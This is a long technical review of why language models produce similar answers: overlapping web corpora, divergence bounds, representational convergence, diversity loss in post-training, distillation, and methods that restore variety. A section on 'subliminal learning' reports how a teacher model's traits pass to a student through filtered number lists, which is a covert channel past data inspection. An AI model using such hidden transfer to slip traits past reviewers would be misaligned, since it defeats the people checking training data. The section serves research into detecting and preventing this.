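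These trends are descriptive and do not identify a cause. Few families released an open model every year, so the researchers used the closest sizes available, and both size and architecture varied. If the 2026 models differ more in size than the 2024 models, that alone could make their answers less similar. Each year has only ten pairs of models, and the significance tests account for the choice of questions but not the choice of families. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

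The one-word answers show no clear overall trend either. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more typical answers, while several recent Claude models gave less typical ones. Across the six main developers, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance once Parikh compared small models only with other small models and large models only with other large ones.

### What a sound measurement needs

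A sound measurement of similarity compares models' answers with people's, uses a baseline that accounts for the similarity that comes from answering the same question, and scores ideas separately from wording. The main studies meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Study | Human answers | Allows for the shared question | Separates ideas from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | No |
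| Schaeffer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, with labels |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | Partly, by comparing with the same model's answers | Yes |
| Wenger and Kenett | Yes | Yes | Partly, with one-word answers |
| D K and Hatzel | Yes | Yes | Yes, by judging narratives |
| Parikh | Yes, in 20 categories | Yes | Yes, with one-word answers |

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories written from different prompts on similar subjects. But two people given the same brief would probably also write more similar stories than two people given related briefs. Without stories by several people for each prompt, we can't tell how much of the 41% is specific to models.

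The best evidence that models vary less than people therefore comes from creativity tests, short stories and one-word answers. The everyday requests in Infinity-Chat, such as advertising copy, explanations and advice, still lack a matched set of human answers. Collecting one is difficult now that online participants may use a language model to write theirs. Schaeffer and colleagues also recommend large-scale human ratings of how similar answers are, so that researchers can see which automatic scores match them.

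If human answers were available, comparing them with the models' answers could be simple. Suppose every model and every person writes one metaphor about time. If 85% of the models choose the river, two models picked at random will both choose it about 72% of the time. If 40% of the people choose it, two people will both do so 16% of the time, and the models' answers are less varied than people's. If 85% of the people also choose it, the models have only reproduced a human cliché.

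## Why training on similar data makes models converge

Much of the similarity between language models comes from pre-training. Developers collect many of the same web pages, train similar networks to predict the next piece of text, and make those networks large enough to fit the text closely. The resulting models all approximate much the same distribution of text, which limits how much they can differ.

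### How much text the corpora share

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that releases regular snapshots. These snapshots have many pages in common. *CCAligned* (2019), a project that matched web pages across languages, combined 68 snapshots from 2013 to 2020. Keeping one copy per web address cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. Two developers who use snapshots from different years may therefore get much of the same text.

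Developers then filter the pages and sometimes reuse each other's work. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose pre-training text came mostly from Common Crawl. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents, removed spam and pages full of repetition, and then removed duplicates in three stages. Where they could, they used text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted from the pages.

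Teams that filter differently still keep much of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared corpora in several languages and found the largest overlaps among those made from Common Crawl. Two of them, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, shared 13.3 million Turkish documents containing 9.19 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The overlap is far from complete, though. *FinGPT* (2023) compared two Finnish corpora made from Common Crawl. The larger one included 65% of the web addresses in the smaller one, but the smaller one included only 29% of those in the larger. Even when both had the same page, the extracted text differed. Between 73% and 84% of five-word sequences matched, depending on which corpus was used as the baseline.

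Because of these small differences, two developers can hold the same pages but share hardly any identical documents, which makes exact matching a poor test of overlap. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half the documents in the OpenWebText corpus also appeared in The Pile, but only because The Pile included OpenWebText as a source. Documents from C4 made up just 0.04% of mC4-en, a corpus ten times larger that comes from a wider selection of the same Common Crawl data.

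Outsiders know much less about the corpora behind commercial models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content when they release a new model, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary must list all large public datasets and give details of the material the developer's own crawlers collected. A year later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that many summaries were very hard to find. Maynard, a blogger who tabulates the summaries, notes that they give data size only in coarse bands. Comparing two summaries might therefore show that the developers used the same public datasets, but not what fraction of their training text overlaps.

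### From shared text to shared predictions

In pre-training, a model reads a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let P be the frequencies of next tokens after some context in the data, and Q the model's probabilities. The average loss after that context is

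average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible next tokens x, and it equals 0 only when Q matches P. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing Q closer to P. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) points out that models that fitted the data perfectly would all be the same.

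Real models don't fit perfectly, but one can still calculate how far apart they could be. The total variation distance (TV) between two models is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens. It runs from 0 to 1. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality relates it to KL divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

Suppose two models, Q₁ and Q₂, each have a KL divergence of at most ε from the data. Each is then within √(ε/2) of P. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from P:

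TV(Q₁, Q₂) ≤ √(ε/2) + √(ε/2) = √(2ε)

If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.2. So if one model gives a word a probability of 70%, the other must give it between 50% and 90%.

For example, suppose the corpus continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. One model gives Canberra a probability of 83% and the other gives it 94%, and both give the rest to Sydney. Their divergences from the data are about 0.020 and 0.012, so both meet the condition. The distance between them is 0.11, well inside the bound.

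The same bound holds on average across contexts. If the average divergence over contexts drawn from the data is at most ε, the average distance between the models is at most √(2ε).

When the two corpora differ, one has to add the distance between them. Let d be the total variation distance between the next-token frequencies in the two corpora after a given context, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the models' divergences from their own corpora. Then

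TV(Q₁, Q₂) ≤ √(ε₁/2) + d + √(ε₂/2)

If the two corpora share 90% of their examples of this context, d is at most 0.1. If both divergences are also 0.02, the models can be at most 0.3 apart.

### What the bound leaves open

The value of 0.02 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure ε for a real model trained on natural text, because the loss includes the entropy of the text, which is unknown. A developer can tell that one model fits better than another, but not how far either is from a perfect fit.

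The bound also applies to one token at a time, and the divergences add up over a longer answer. At 0.02 per token, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible divergence, after 25 tokens. The derivation therefore explains why models tend to choose similar next words, but not why they write similar essays.

The bound is also weak for rare prompts. If one context in a thousand is of a certain kind, a model could have a divergence of 20 on those contexts and still average 0.02 overall, as long as it fitted the rest perfectly. A divergence of 20 is enough for two models to disagree completely on those contexts. The bound does not cover prompts unlike anything in the data.

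If models also behave alike on unfamiliar prompts, they must generalise in similar ways. Researchers call a network's tendency to favour some patterns over others its inductive bias. Two models asked for the plural of "trabbet", an invented noun, will probably both answer "trabbets", because both have learned the regular rule and favour it over an arbitrary exception. Nearly all large language models use variants of the same architecture, the transformer, and similar training procedures, so they may well share many inductive biases.

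### Why models learn the same mistakes

The loss rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the passages on an obscure subject repeat a myth. If a model's divergence from the data is at most 0.02, the probability it gives each answer is within 0.1 of that answer's share of the passages, so it gives the myth at least 60%. If the software always picks the most likely answer, every model that fits the data this well will repeat the myth.

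Gaps in the corpus can also make models converge. When the corpus contains little about a subject, a model has to extrapolate from better-documented cases. Models trained on the same cases are likely to extrapolate in the same way.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) looked for this effect using questions about the world's writing systems, many of which have little text online. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models got between 74.5% and 81.5% of the answers right. All four were wrong on 172 questions, compared with about 5 expected if their errors had been independent and all questions equally hard.

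Fukui then compared how often each model wrongly answered yes or no about each feature with the rate that the feature's frequency in the database would predict. Across the ten features, the differences between the actual and predicted rates had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between models. In 137 of the 172 shared errors, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, according to the database. Of these errors, 75 were about religious use. Fukui argues that online text often describes unfamiliar scripts as ancient or sacred, so the models apply that description to all of them.

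The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only ten data points. Across the 300 scripts, the models' accuracy correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, so they differed a good deal in which scripts they were accurate on. Removing the religion question hardly changed the correlations between features, but it left only 97 shared errors.

The answer key is a bigger problem. Fukui built the database with help from Claude, and he acknowledges that experts could disagree about the religion question. Some of the other shared "errors" appear to be correct answers. The database lists Arabic script as having no diacritics and Demotic, a late Egyptian script, as not running from right to left, but standard descriptions contradict both entries. Such mistakes inflate both the number of shared errors and the correlations.

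The study also can't show whether the corpus causes the errors. The four models share methods as well as text, and a general tendency to answer yes would produce many of the same errors. A better test would be to train models on corpora that describe the same scripts differently and see whether the errors change.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that models are becoming alike internally. A network turns each input into a vector, called a representation. They hypothesized that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows correspond to the images and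 text in the training data.

To compare a language model with a vision model, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. The score is the average share of matches, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for chance. Better language models scored higher with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

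Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available representation. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, and this bias may be stronger in larger ones, so they tend to learn similar representations even when others fit the data.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one description and neither loses any information. They consider models that learn which observations tend to occur together. With enough data and training, such a model represents the similarity of two observations, a and b, as their pointwise mutual information (plus a constant):

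PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. Since each picture corresponds to exactly one description, pictures and descriptions have the same co-occurrence statistics, so both models end up with the same similarities. Real observations, however, lose information. The researchers point out that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

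Later work questioned the measurements. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and captured only coarse similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that some measures rise with the number of dimensions in a representation. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

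Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times to see how high the scores went by chance, then corrected the scores for this. Linear CKA measures how well the overall pattern of similarities among all the items matches between models. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the overall layout.

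*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The researchers connected all the items in each representation using the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement also rose with model size, but it weakened when the links had to have similar lengths as well. On this evidence, models agree on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on exact distances.

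Another criticism is that 1,024 pictures are too few to reveal fine distinctions. The nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle in a small collection, but in a large one a vision model may pick a car in the same position while a language model picks a caption that names the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared one vision model with one language model and found that the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that part of the fall comes from the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each item in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models were scored on the same stricter test, and their scores fell much less.

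Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models did better on reasoning tests but were no more similar to vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and that their similarity scores had levelled off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions are part of the reason. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.46 with similarity to a vision model when the researchers used the original Wikipedia captions. The correlation was 0.66 when they used detailed captions written by people. Scores on a mathematics test were not significantly correlated with similarity.

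Most of this dispute is about text and images, and the evidence for similarity among language models is stronger. Koepke and colleagues took captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and measured the similarity of every pair of captions in language models from different families. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports nearest-neighbour scores of about 0.5 for models of the same kind and just above 0.3 for the best pairs of a language model and a vision model.

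*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but sees no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations do not establish a single underlying reality. Language models could resemble each other simply because they learned from the same text, whether or not it describes the world accurately.

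Similar predictions do not guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models from a broad class can both be arbitrarily close to a perfect fit and still have entirely different representations. The bound in the previous derivation therefore can't explain alone why representations converge. An explanation needs another factor, such as the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe.

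### Whether larger models vary less

If scale makes models fit the data more closely, larger models should differ less from each other. Statistical theory offers some support for this in its study of variance, which is how much predictions change from one training run to another. In several studies of neural networks, variance rose to a peak and then fell as the networks grew, although it was once commonly expected to keep rising. Some variance remained even in very large networks, including some caused by which examples happened to be in the training data.

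Fehlauer and colleagues tested the idea on five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). For each size, they used five training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance events in training. At many points in training, they used KL divergence to measure how much the runs' predictions differed.

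At first, the runs all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. By about step 256, they had learned how common each token is and had become much more similar. They then became less similar until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started. All the models improved throughout, so a better fit does not always make two models more similar, although it does tighten the bound on how different they can be.

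Convergence also depended on the kind of word. The runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. This fits the derivation, because rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so a model can predict them badly without raising it much.

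Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues. Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shared errors, which is indirect evidence that it continues in larger models, but the models they studied differ in much more than size.

### What keeps models apart

Random seeds probably matter less in large models than in small ones, but differences in data do not shrink with scale. In the bound, a closer fit reduces ε₁ and ε₂ but does not change d, the distance between the corpora. Two models that fit different corpora perfectly would be exactly as far apart as the corpora are.

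Private and licensed data are one source of such differences. Maynard paraphrases a typical description of training data as a mix of public information, licensed data and material generated by the developer's own teams. It is hard for outsiders to know how much the last two add. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that EU rules let developers describe some private third-party datasets in general terms, unless the datasets' existence is already public. The effect of private and licensed data probably varies by subject. A licensed medical archive that makes up 1% of a developer's corpus may change the model's answers to everyday requests very little, but change its answers about rare diseases a lot, because the archive could supply most of the text on them.

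Plenty of text also exists outside the standard web corpora. About nine in ten documents in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDF files, had no match in the three German datasets it was compared with. A developer that collects such material for one language or field can give its model knowledge that other models lack. This advantage may not last if the collection is public, because competitors can train on it too.

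Less common languages could make models either more different or more alike. With little text to learn from, models fit the data less closely and have more room to differ, as they did in how well they knew particular scripts in Fukui's study. But they may fill the gaps with the same assumptions from better-documented languages.

Developers also mix their data in different proportions, and this may affect models' strengths more than their answers. Suppose one developer makes code 30% of its corpus and another makes it 10%, and both draw the code from the same public projects. After a line of a program, the likely next tokens are the same in both corpora, so both models learn to predict the same tokens. The first will probably predict them more accurately, because it is trained on more examples. The two models would then have different strengths, but where the second succeeded at coding, it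 would often give the same answer as the first.

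## How later training and learning from other models' outputs reduce variety

After pre-training, a base model can continue most prompts in many different ways. Post-training usually reduces that variety. Two models could end up with different answers, but models trained on similar text often end up with the same ones. Developers also train models on answers written by other models, which passes patterns directly from one model to another.

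### What each stage does to the spread of answers

Post-training usually has three stages. Instruction tuning teaches the base model to predict example answers, much as it learned to predict web text. Preference tuning then trains it on comparisons that people or other models make between answers. Last, reinforcement learning trains it on tasks that a program can check.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each post-training stage of three Olmo 3 versions that share a base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the first two stages. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The researchers removed the reasoning and measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the answers.

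| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in instruction tuning, where its examples came from just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider mix, but its developers started from the instruction-tuned Think model rather than the base model, which complicates the comparison. The wider mix restored some of the variety Think had lost, and preference tuning then removed much of it.

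Some of the variety that post-training removed was among wrong answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

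Instruction tuning does not always reduce variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the variety of an earlier Olmo model fell at every stage. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the data they are meant to match. Further tuning brought models closer to the data, whether they started with more or less variety. This makes sense because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, however varied they are.

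### Why preference tuning favours typical answers

In preference tuning, developers usually reward the model for preferred answers and penalise it for moving far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, called the reference distribution, and let r(y) be the reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

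where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with a KL penalty keeps answers with equal rewards in their original proportions, so a rare answer stays rare even if it is just as good as a common one. They also point out that when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, a penalty weight (β) of 0.001 makes the first about 22,000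 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the second.

Typical answers gain a further advantage if raters prefer them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and model the reward as true quality plus α ln π₀(y). Substituting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, so starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

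If two models both start with these probabilities, the chance that they give the same answer rises from 38% to 50%. But sharpening can also make models agree less often. If one model starts at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the other at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, they agree 41% of the time. If training raises the probabilities to the tenth power, they agree only 18% of the time, because each model now gives its own most likely answer about 90% of the time. Preference tuning therefore makes models more alike mainly where pre-training has given them the same most likely answer.

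Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias with 6,874 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

Part of that preference may be reasonable, since one of two equally correct answers can still be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more typical. The estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured likelihood per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The data therefore support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size.

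### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When a program scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, all right answers earn the same reward. By the formula above, training should make wrong answers rare and leave the right ones in their original proportions. Two models trained this way would agree more only because both were right more often.

In practice, training can also narrow the range of right answers, because a model learns from its own attempts. If it solves a problem by algebra in 60 attempts out of 100 and by trial and error in 10, training reinforces algebra six times as often, so the model chooses it more in the next round. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. *Expected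 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause the narrowing, even when the model explores well.

How much variety this stage removes depends on how much the model still has. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Olmo's Instruct version. The Think version, which had already lost most of its variety, regained a little on most tasks.

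A model whose answers vary less gains less from repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy on the same problems by 24%, but Think's by only 0.4%. Think was already 93% accurate, so it had less room to improve. On questions that test common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made all the models less accurate, because they repeatedly gave the misconception as their answer.

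### Recovering variety with a prompt

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a range of jokes produces a typical range, which is closer to what the model learned in pre-training. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a public pre-training corpus, whereas ordinary requests kept producing California and Texas.

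The researchers also tested poem continuation on models from each training stage of Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. That left 23.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

Human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4:

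| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

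These tests measure variety within one model. If the method restores the distribution a model learned in pre-training, and different models learned similar distributions, a user who tries it on two models may get two varied lists that largely overlap.

### What base models already favour

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) use three sets of experiments in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* to argue that later stages of training may only have exposed answers that a model already strongly favoured before post-training. They first asked four post-trained models the 100 test questions from Jiang and colleagues' study, 50 times each, and measured the average embedding similarity of each model's answers.

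| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

They conclude that answers are very similar even before preference tuning. The Olmo scores support this better than the Tülu scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found scores of 0.70 to 0.72 even for answers that expressed different ideas, so 0.71 is not clearly high, and preference tuning raised both Tülu models' scores by about 0.09. The test also leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much instruction tuning added to the similarity.

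The second set of experiments changed the training data directly. The researchers tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, then had it write 100 metaphors about each of five topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). For four of the five, one metaphor was clearly the most common, such as the river for time, even though none of these most common metaphors appeared in the training metaphors.

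They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the comparison that was already most common, the comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn implausible comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, from one example, and the river still appeared in 48% of its metaphors for time. It did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times.

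Finally, they tested base models, which have had no further training. The models produced fairly varied continuations of the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as a chatbot might, made the answers much more uniform. Llama's answer was then a river 87% of the time, while Olmo's was a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3's was a thief 76% of the time.

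These results are good evidence that some strong preferences come from pre-training, but they don't show that later training only reveals them. Base models seem to have several preferences at once. Llama chose the river 82% of the time when the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, but only 27% of the time when it began with three less common ones. Olmo's base model preferred the thief, yet all the sample answers the researchers print from post-trained Olmo models use the river. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that later training can change which preference is strongest, and so make models that started out different more similar.

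Five to seven examples is also a low threshold. They made up less than 1% of the training set, although the model trained on the set up to 15 times. Real training sets can repeat a pattern far more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

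The training experiments used a single small model, five topics and one kind of task, and the researchers did not examine the pre-training text. That text may also include chatbot-style conversations, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. For now, the most likely account is that a model's favoured outputs come from pre-training, while post-training determines how strongly it favours them and sometimes which one it favours most.

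### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher model's text or to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token. The bound from pre-training applies with the teacher in place of the corpus, so two students that closely match the same teacher must also be close to each other on the kind of text used for distillation, even if their base models differ. A teacher that compares time to a river in 85% of its metaphors will pass on that habit, along with its mistakes, unless the developer filters them out.

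The open model Olmo 3 is a well-documented case of training on outputs from other developers' models. Its Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and by DeepSeek-R1, as Karouzos and colleagues describe. The later training data for its Instruct version included outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A GPT model also judged some of the answers used for preference tuning, so some of Olmo 3's standards for a good answer came from an OpenAI model. Developers also distil within their own model families, as Google did when it trained smaller Gemma 2 models on the probabilities of larger ones. Outsiders know much less about how often commercial developers use competitors' outputs.

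Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to train on the outputs of several models that were themselves trained differently. The benefit will be smaller if those models already resemble one another. Think and Instruct ended with about the same variety despite their different data, so learning from more models may only delay the loss of variety.

Repetitive synthetic data can also make the model trained on it less capable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 math questions each, had a Qwen model solve them, and trained smaller Qwen models on the solutions. With questions from ordinary prompts, the smaller models' average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6%. With questions from the best version of verbalized sampling, it rose to 37.5%. This gives developers a reason to vary their synthetic questions, although all the smaller models in this experiment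 learned their solutions from the same model. Repeated training on model-written text can also make models lose rarer knowledge.

### Hidden traits

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before this training.

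Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picked up the teacher's traits when the two had the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights were independent. Their explanation is that training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can transfer other traits if the two started with the same weights.

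Later results conflict on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, but not when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model.

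They also found transfer between models that did not share starting weights, though it was much weaker with lists of numbers. The table shows how often a student favoured the chosen animal more than every comparison student did, and how much its preference typically rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
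| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger Olmo and Qwen models. Hidden traits therefore pass through lists of numbers mainly between models that are already closely related.

Tang and colleagues found a different pattern when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it transferred more strongly than from a teacher built from the student's own base model. The signal is less hidden here, because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Removing the names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer. But developers increasingly use this kind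 of distillation in post-training, so cleaning the text may not be enough to prevent a teacher's traits from transferring to a student.

### Training that rewards variety

Developers can reward variety as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Darling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Because the two are multiplied, a bad answer gets little reward even if it is unusual.

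| Llama model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate in a quality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70B | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Before this training, the 70B model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to buy a leather wallet. Afterwards, it recommended Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. The count of distinct answers may overstate the gain in variety, because the classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human labels. But a separate AI judge rated the answers' quality higher after training.

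GX-Chen and colleagues instead use the formula for the optimum to correct the reward. Two good answers end up equally likely if r(y) + β ln π₀(y) is the same for both, so the method adds a bonus to the reward for the answer that was less likely at the start. If three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.1, bonuses of 0, 0.051 and 0.092 bring each probability to one-third. The researchers report that the method increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

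Other methods draw variety from the base model or earlier solutions. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) tunes models on text that combines passages from a base model and a post-trained one, and reports more varied stories with little loss of quality. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers back into the post-trained model.

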